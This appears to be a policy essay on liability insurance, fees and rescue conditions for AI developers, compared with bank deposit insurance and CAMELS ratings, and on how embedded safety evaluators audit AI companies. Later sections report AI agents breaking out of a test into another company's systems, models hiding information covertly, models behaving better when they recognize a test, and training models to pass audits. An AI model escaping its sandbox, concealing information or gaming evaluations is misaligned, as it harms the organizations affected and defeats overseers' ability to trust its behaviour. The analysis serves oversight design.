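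The nuclear fees also did little to encourage safety. The government calculated each fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power output by a fixed amount, so an operator could lower its fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more carefully. Trout criticizes this, but a fee based on computing power could have the same fault. One of his sample survey questions is about how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. A single developer's precautions would hardly change the answer, so they would hardly change its fee unless the agency also adjusted the fee for each developer.

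Trout would spend the fees on safety research that all developers could use. Under a method called quadratic financing, the government would add more money to projects that many developers support. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government would add $12 million, bringing the total to $16 million. It would add nothing to a $4 million contribution from a single developer.

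### Asking experts to set the price

A government agency would estimate how much damage each kind of disaster would do. It would survey outside experts and the developers, perhaps once a year, to estimate how likely each one is. Trout proposes using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method Prelec published in 2004, to reward honest answers.

Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. Suppose the question is whether a certain model has more than a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster within a year. The group predicts that 20 percent will say yes, but 30 percent do. "Yes" is 1.5 times as common as predicted and scores 0.41, the natural logarithm of 1.5. "No" is less common than predicted, at 70 percent instead of 80, and scores −0.13.

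This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high will expect more people to share that belief than the group predicts, and so expects to earn the most by reporting it. This works only if the expert also believes that most of the others are honest.

Developers would have a reason to report low risks, since their fees would depend on the survey answers. Trout suggests surveying many more independent experts than developers and ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. A developer could still raise its rivals' fees by exaggerating their risks. Trout sees the incentive to do so as a way to stop developers from agreeing to report low risks, though it would not make their answers accurate.

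The larger difficulty is that honest experts can all be wrong. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) compares an early estimate by insurers of one serious nuclear accident per 400 years of reactor operation with a government report's estimate of one per 20,000. The insurers' estimate was much closer to the actual rate. This supports Trout's view that people with money at stake can price rare disasters, but it also shows how far wrong an official estimate can be.

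### What a fair fee would be

Suppose the government covers a developer for $100 billion of losses. If the annual chance of a disaster that costs the full amount is 0.01 percent, the fair fee is $10 million a year. If the chance is 1 percent, the fair fee is $1 billion. (The option model would add something for losses that arrive in bad times.)

Experience can't yet show which fee is right. If five developers had each operated for five years without such a disaster, their combined record would be 25 developer-years.

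| Annual chance of disaster | Fair fee | Chance of 25 years without one | Fee saved by halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $10 million | 99.8% | $5 million |
| 0.1% | $100 million | 97.5% | $50 million |
| 1% | $1 billion | 78% | $500 million |

A clean record would be likely even at the highest risk in the table. At a 1 percent annual risk, the chance of a clean record would fall to 1 in 20 only after about 300 developer-years. Five developers would need 60 years to reach that total, and their models would have changed completely by then.

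The FDIC can estimate failure rates much more precisely, because it based its small-bank formula on hundreds of failures. An estimate based on 400 independent failures would usually be within about 10 percent of the true rate, though the real error is larger because banks tend to fail together. The highest bank premium rate is now about six times the lowest, a range that reflects differences the FDIC can measure between banks, whereas the hundredfold range in the example reflects uncertainty about a single developer.

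A fee that is too low also gives a developer too little reason to be careful. The developer in the earlier example could halve a 1 percent risk by spending $300 million a year. An accurate fee would then fall by $500 million, so the developer would take the precaution. If the government thought the risk was only 0.01 percent, the fee would fall by $5 million, and the developer would not take it. A fee that is too high could drive out a safe company. A developer with $5 billion in revenue would lose a fifth of it to a $1 billion fee, even if its true risk justified only $10 million.

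Trout, who now works for a company that insures AI risks, argues that even crude prices would slow the race between developers, because larger and more active companies would pay more. That is plausible, but like raising every bank's premium, it would discourage growth without rewarding precautions.

### Developers that cover one another

Friedman would require other AI developers to cover what a bankrupt developer could not pay. The proposal is based on state guaranty associations, through which insurance companies pay the policyholders of a failed competitor. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

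If the $50 billion developer causes the $100 billion disaster and pays everything it has, three other developers with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent would cover the remaining $50 billion by paying $25 billion, $15 billion and $10 billion. Halving the risk would save these three a total of $250 million a year on average, and would save the first developer another $250 million. All four together would gain $500 million from a $300 million precaution that the first developer had no reason to take on its own, so the other three could profitably pay part of the cost or press the first developer to take it.

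For this reason, Friedman expects developers to share safety tools and agree on outside audits, and would give them an antitrust exemption if necessary. Rival developers may also spot dangerous practices sooner than a government office would.

Banks have shared losses through the insurance fund since 1933, but this has not made them effective supervisors of one another, because any one of several thousand banks gains very little by watching a competitor. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so if they shared losses, each would have much more to gain from monitoring the others, although it would still prefer that its rivals do the monitoring. Developers would also need access to secrets that their competitors have good reason to protect.

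Friedman compares the proposed formula with the FDIC's, but the FDIC's uses examiners' ratings and bad loans as well as measures of a bank's business. The proposed formula uses computing power and revenue, which mostly measure size, so a developer could not reduce its share by being more careful. The other developers might also be unable to pay, because a disaster at one company could make investors pull out of the whole industry just as the payments came due.

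A mutual insurer, owned by the developers, would reduce that problem by collecting money in advance. Trout favors a mutual, and would have the government mandate coverage if the industry fails to form one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) adds that developers could lend engineers to the mutual, and that the law could require it to search for new threats. The government would still have to ensure that the owners did not set their own premiums too low.

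### Whether audits and fees can restore care

The California committee objected to SB 813 mainly on the grounds that immunity removes the incentive to take care. Supporters of conditional protection reply that audits or fees can restore it. The example of the $300 million precaution, which assumes that the protection covers the whole disaster, shows when each side is right.

| Arrangement | Does the developer take the precaution? | Who pays for a $100 billion disaster? |
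|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | No, because it saves only $250 million | The developer and the victims, half each |
| Shield without an audit | No, because it saves nothing | The victims |
| Shield with an audit that requires the precaution | Yes, to avoid $500 million a year in expected damages | The victims |
| Indemnity with an accurate fee | Yes, because the fee falls by $500 million | The state |
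| Indemnity with a fee based on size | No, because the fee stays the same | The state |
| Shared residual liability | Only if the other developers help or insist | The developer and its rivals, half each |

An audited shield can thus lead developers to take more care than ordinary liability would, which is the strongest point in Ball's favor. But this works only if the auditor knows which precautions matter and can tell whether the developer has taken them. If the auditor overlooks a missing precaution, the developer keeps the shield and saves the $300 million. The committee also worried that certified companies would do the minimum and ignore dangers that appeared later. They would have plenty of time to do so between yearly audits, as banks do between examinations.

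Even with a perfect audit, the shield would also prevent the victims in the example from recovering from the developer the $50 billion they would receive under ordinary liability. A fee-funded indemnity would compensate them, so it is a closer counterpart to deposit insurance than a shield is.

Trout accepts that insurance can encourage risk-taking, but argues that insurers reduce harm when companies were already too careless. He cites workplace injuries, which fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after laws had made employers liable and insurers had begun inspecting factories. But factory accidents were common enough for insurers to learn from, and much else changed in those years. Nuclear power is a closer comparison for rare disasters. Serious safety incidents there have fallen more than tenfold, but federal regulators also supervise the plants closely, so it is hard to tell how much of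 the decline is due to insurers.

### The Treasury's refusal

The Trump administration has rejected a general liability waiver. On September 15, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the government should not give AI developers "a blank check on liability" (FedScoop, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, 2026). He argued that holding developers liable for what they build was the best guarantee of safety. He repeated the refusal in a CNBC interview and added that developers could slow down whenever they wanted (Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, 2026).

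Bessent said the developers were asking for an exemption, but their requests differed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had proposed a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety while companies worked toward voluntary standards. That sounds like relief from antitrust law to let competitors talk to each other, rather than immunity from paying victims. Bessent's description fits OpenAI better, since the company had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI.

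Bessent also held OpenAI's managers responsible when the company's agents broke out of a test and into a database at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Ball's plan would leave OpenAI liable for that incident too, because it involved no misuse by a customer. Bessent's objection is therefore strongest against a blanket exemption, though he gave no sign that he would accept a narrower one.

Relying on lawsuits has a weakness, because experts doubt that US law clearly covers harm from AI agents that act on their own (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). If victims can't establish who is responsible, developers are partly shielded without meeting any conditions. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Law360) reports that a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make such suits easier.

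### Conditions on a rescue

A developer might also need rescuing because it can't repay its debts, even if its models have harmed nobody. In the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Matthew Scherer opposes a bailout in that case. He argues that AI companies are not vital to the economy, that their failure would not spread as a bank's can, and that other policies would deal better with the effects of a crash. The institute also counts relief from legal obligations as a covert bailout, so by its definition a liability shield for a struggling developer could be one even if the Treasury paid nothing.

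The institute's own figures suggest that a refusal would be hard to maintain. In March 2026, eight US technology companies made up 36 percent of the S&P 500's value, and about 60 percent of Americans owned shares. Within weeks of the backstop controversy in November 2025, David Sacks, who had ruled out a bailout, wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession.

If the government might give in to pressure to rescue an AI developer, it would do better to set the conditions beforehand than to rescue the company without screening it, as it did with the largest banks in 2008. The objection is that publishing the terms makes a rescue look more likely, so they would have to be harsh enough that no owner or lender would want to rely on them.

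Friedman suggests conditions for developers whose disasters cost their rivals money. They could have to repay the money over time and could lose access to government grants and legal protections. But Friedman would consider keeping a failing developer in business if it were close to a safety breakthrough, or if a less careful company might buy its technology. Almost any developer could claim to be close to a breakthrough, and officials would struggle to check that claim.

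The worry about who would get a failed developer's technology is more serious, but the government could address it without saving the owners. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, the government protected its depositors and let its shareholders lose their money. It could similarly pay for the staff and running costs needed to keep a failed developer's models secure while a court sold or closed the business. Lenders would have to take losses along with shareholders, or the hope of a rescue would still let developers borrow too cheaply.

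## Whether AI safety audits can do the work of a supervisory rating

Making public support depend on a safety audit only helps if auditors can tell a careful developer from a careless one. Even bank examiners, who have decades of practice, sometimes grade the same bank differently. AI evaluators have only recently begun to work inside the companies they judge. Some have published unwelcome findings, which is encouraging. But the companies largely decide what evaluators can see, and there is no long record of disasters for checking whose judgments are right.

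### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the December commitments list as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks for:

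- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these and makes sure that repairs happen

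The outside auditor assesses controls that the company designed, so a company with modest controls that work as intended could do well, as it could in the yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published deadlines it had agreed on with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines.

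| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

The companies' deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before their deadline for settling the standards for the controls that the auditors will assess. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

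There is no penalty for missing any of these dates either. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. The text mentions that laws might follow. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

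The accord offers the companies nothing in return. At the signing, Trump repeated his support for building data centers quickly (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026), but he did not make that support depend on the audits. He also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Such a board could one day tie government support to the audits, but he gave no details of its powers.

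### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to bring in outsiders before the December deadlines. In an essay that September, Amodei promised "ongoing, employee-like access" for embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside the company) and cited bank supervision as a precedent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

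Six METR staff now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues, and compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station at the largest banks. METR will publish its own assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can remove certain categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR is allowed to say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

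Sam Altman had made a similar promise for OpenAI in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms are tighter than Anthropic's. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

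| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Non-public information, and all results for models used only inside OpenAI |
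| Can the evaluator tell readers about the limits? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Transluce can ask for more access as it goes, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Access to employees is also in dispute. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist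 yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the program falls short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. He also notes that OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, and considers that plausible. If he is right, a six-week project on selected records may be enough to satisfy the accord's third layer.

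The terms these organizations have described give none of them the power to stop a release or order a repair, and an AI evaluator's main power is to publish its findings. A resident bank examiner, by contrast, has the legal power to demand records and works for an agency that can restrict what the bank does.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. After seeing non-public material from the company, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. A bank examiner who found a similar gap in a bank's risk analysis could lower the bank's management grade, which could raise its deposit insurance premium. METR's finding had no such automatic effect on Anthropic.

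### What METR's November report showed

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is the best example so far of what an evaluator can learn from inside a developer, and of what readers may not be allowed to see. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes it. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing.

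That is roughly 1,100 hours of work, less than half of what the Federal Reserve's planning tool recommended for examining Silicon Valley Bank's lending alone in 2020. METR's question was narrower than the scope of a bank examination, so its smaller team may have been adequate, but a team that size would not be adequate to rate everything a developer does.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This matters for safety because faster development leaves less time to find faults before the next model arrives.

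According to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Narrow categories can evidently cover much of what matters. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to the chair of a British parliamentary committee, Anthropic's UK head, White (2026), said the company broadly agreed with the conclusions but would not hand over the full version. White said the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work".

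The chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day under the same title (Byrne, 2026). He accepted the case against publication but asked for a confidential copy by December 11. His request seems reasonable, since commercial secrecy is a much weaker reason to withhold evidence from a legislature that can protect it than from competitors. Bank examiners likewise read confidential information about the banks they supervise.

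### Who pays the evaluators

METR and Transluce accept no payment from the companies for this work, though the companies supply free computing. Anthropic, by contrast, is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture will test models and their safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that Anthropic itself says pooled or government money would be better.

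Payment by the company does not by itself disqualify an audit. National banks pay the OCC fees that cover the cost of supervising them. But a bank can't set those fees, choose its examiners or end the examination unless it changes its charter. Anthropic could decline to renew Accenture's contract after a harsh report, and Accenture would know this while writing the report.

Unpaid evaluators can depend on a company in other ways. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it lacks independence, staff and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. METR's critical review of Anthropic's risk report is some evidence that these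 ties have not silenced it. But the point about authority still stands, because METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent.

METR acknowledged, in connection with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), that it had to assume Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith. It did not think its methods would hold up against a developer that was trying to game the review.

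### Grades for audits and grades for developers

In 2026, AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, proposed a scale of four assurance levels. The lowest is an audit of limited length, and the highest is continuous checking that would hold up against deliberate deception. An official could use the scale to judge how far to trust an audit, which would be useful when one evaluator has had six weeks and another has worked on site for a year.

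An assurance level describes how thorough an audit was, so it is not equivalent to a CAMELS rating, which assesses the bank itself. A reckless developer could undergo the most thorough audit available and fail it, and a careful developer could have a low assurance level because it had only a brief check. A government that gave contracts to every developer with a top-level audit would be rewarding openness, whatever the auditors had found. It would need a second scale to rate the auditors' findings.

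Published ratings of AI developers don't yet amount to a supervisory rating. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores what OpenAI discloses, item by item. OpenAI got 0 for explaining how it acquires training data, even though it had said the data came from the public internet, partners, users and human trainers. Because the report scores disclosure, a developer could do well by describing a dangerous model in full.

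The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, grades AI companies on safety partly from their answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI answered that the US and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had helped it test for key risks, and that outside assessors had received early and final versions of its o3 model. The answer is evidence that tests took place, but it is OpenAI's own account, and readers can infer little from the number of testers about how the company used their results.

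These two ratings could disagree about a company without either being wrong, because they measure different things. The study of federal and state bank examiners was informative because both groups graded the same banks on the same scale. OpenAI's pilots, as they stand, don't allow a similar comparison. Apollo is looking for models that covertly work against their developer, METR is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and Transluce is reviewing the company's internal tests. Each project may be useful, but together they can't show whether evaluators agree, because each addresses a different question.

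OpenAI could test whether two audit teams reach the same conclusion by giving them the same question and the same records and keeping them apart until both have reported. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

### Models that recognize a test

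An AI model may behave better when there are signs that someone is testing it, whereas a borrower is no more likely to repay a loan because a bank examiner is reviewing it. In a 2025 experiment, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately hiding relevant information from the user. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in tests unlike those used in training. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognizing tests.

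A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test could badly mislead an auditor. Suppose it misbehaves in 10 percent of tasks when nothing suggests a test, and in 0.1 percent when something does. If it recognizes 95 percent of the auditor's tests, the auditor will see misbehavior in about 0.6 percent of them. The true rate in ordinary use is about 17 times as high. Running ten times as many tests would make the auditor more confident in the 0.6 percent figure without bringing it closer to the true rate.

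Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one of three reasons why testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. The other two are that a model can do harm inside the company long before release, and that safety depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as the model. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems at a much earlier stage of development, so a test of the final version could not have prevented the break-in.

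Evaluators embedded in the company should help with all of this. They can read records of what models did during real work, rather than in staged tests the models might recognize, and check whether the company's monitors caught the bad cases. Apollo's pilot includes a search for attempts at subversion during OpenAI's internal use of its models. This looks more like a bank examiner's review of loan files than a stress test, and it is probably the better template for an AI rating. It works only if the company hands over a fair sample of the records.

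### How the audits compare with CAMELS

| | CAMELS rating | AI audits in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common scale | Grades from 1 to 5, with written definitions, for every bank | No shared grades; evaluators answer different questions |
| Access to records | Examiners have a legal right to them | By agreement, and the company can refuse |
| Outcomes to test against | Hundreds of recent bank failures | Some reported incidents, but no catastrophe |
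| Frequency | Usually every 12 or 18 months | Irregular, apart from METR's continuing access at Anthropic |
| Appeal | The bank can appeal to its regulator | At OpenAI, Transluce can appeal to the company's executives and a board committee |
| Confidentiality | Secret from the public but open to the government | Published with removals; the government may see no more than the public |
| Consequences | Premiums, emergency credit, expansion, enforcement | Mainly publicity |

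The row on appeals shows that bank supervisors have a power over banks that Transluce lacks over OpenAI. A bank that dislikes its rating has to persuade the government to change it, and Congress has required regulators to offer such appeals since 1994. When Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or removals, Transluce has to appeal, and OpenAI's side decides. The board committee will at least receive Transluce's findings in full. A government that attached contracts or legal protection to an audit would also have to give developers a real appeal, because a mistaken grade could then do them serious harm.

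The only advantage AI audits may have over supervisory ratings is that their results can be published more safely. A developer has no depositors who might run, so a poor published result is less likely to destroy the company before it can fix the problems. Publication also lets customers, investors and legislators act on the result. The best arrangement would probably combine a public grade and summary with a full version that officials can read in confidence.

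The frequency of audits is easier to fix. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its assessments of particular models. Six are dated between January 31 and April 16, 2025, and none between November 19, 2025 and June 26, 2026. The assessments tend to follow the release of new models, whereas regulators examine banks regularly, whether or not the banks have done anything new. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which falls within that gap, was a step toward regular examination. It assessed companies instead of individual models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. The participating companies shared their most capable internal models, but they approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

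The lack of outcomes to check the grades against will be the hardest gap to close. Reported incidents help somewhat. Anthropic, for example, has disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems without permission. If auditors graded six developers and the grades were worthless, the developer with the worst grade would still have the next serious incident one time in six. Three in a row there would be much stronger evidence that the grades mean something, since luck would produce that only about once in 216 times.

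Even that calculation assumes that every developer would otherwise be equally likely to have an incident. But a company that runs more agents has more chances for one to go wrong, and a company that searches hard for incidents and reports them honestly will seem worse than one that doesn't look. Auditors would need figures for how much each company uses its models, and a common definition of an incident. They would also have to assume that whatever prevents small break-ins helps prevent disasters, which may be false.

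### The case for starting with coarse gates

Supporters of conditions can reply that bank regulators also began with an imperfect measure. The FDIC's first nine premium groups were crude, but they put banks roughly in order of risk. A government could likewise start with a few yes-or-no requirements for AI developers and add finer grades later.

METR's figures for Anthropic show why fine grades would be premature. Its central estimate from test scores was that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If a government charged developers a fee in proportion to this number, the choice of statistical method could almost triple the fee. Even with a single cutoff at 1.5, the same company could pass or fail depending on the method.

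A requirement to let outsiders make the measurement has no such problem. Other requirements that an auditor could already check with some confidence include these:

- The evaluators can use the developer's most capable internal models, including unreleased ones.
- Employees can talk to them without the company's permission.
- A government official with the right clearance can read whatever the company removes from the public report.
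- The company reports serious incidents within a fixed number of days.
- It repairs the faults it has agreed to repair by the agreed date.

This resembles the discount that the FDIC has proposed for banks that can fill a data room within 48 hours. A company can meet these conditions by its own efforts, and any honest checker would reach the same answer. The conditions would also produce the comparable records that a proper rating needs. OpenAI's pilots, on their current terms, would fail the second requirement.

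A developer could meet every requirement and still build a dangerous model. Officials would have to describe the requirements as a test of openness, because if they presented them as a certificate of safety, customers and courts might trust them too much.

### The case against attaching money to an immature measure

Critics worry that financial rewards would spoil the audits before they become reliable. Suppose a developer could get $50 million of public support by passing a test of its model's behavior. It could fix the underlying fault for $20 million, or spend $2 million training the model to do well on such tests. With no support at stake, it might do neither. With support, fixing the fault leaves it $30 million ahead. The shortcut leaves it $48 million ahead if the auditor misses it, but $2 million behind if the auditor detects it and the developer gets no support. On average, the shortcut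 pays better if the chance of detection is below 36 percent.

Today's auditors may not reach that level, given how METR described its own methods and how well models can recognize tests. A developer that used a public test in training could, without intending to cheat, get a model that is good at passing the test and little else. Apollo Research says its joint work with OpenAI found that models can increasingly favor their graders' preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning continues.

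Tying money to audit results could also reduce the information that audits depend on. If each reported incident counted against a developer's support, managers would have a reason to look less hard for incidents and to record fewer of them. The FDIC left reserves against bad loans out of its 2007 premium formula to avoid a similar problem. Employees who now speak freely to METR might be more careful if their company could lose a contract over a remark.

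These objections are strong against rewarding companies for good findings but much weaker against rewarding them for giving auditors access. A company can't use training to get around a requirement to open its records, and if it secretly withholds some of them, it breaks a rule that a court can understand. It would therefore make sense to make support conditional on access first, and to attach no financial consequences to the findings for a while, unless auditors find a danger that needs immediate action.

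It is fair to ask how long that should last, because developers could always argue that the measure isn't ready. US regulators adopted the CAMEL rating in 1979 but did not use it to set premiums until 1993, after the worst wave of bank failures since the 1930s had given them plenty of evidence on how it performed. Evidence on AI audits should not have to come from a similar wave of failures. Paying two independent teams to examine every developer that takes public support would show much sooner whether the teams' grades agree, though agreement would not prove the grades right.
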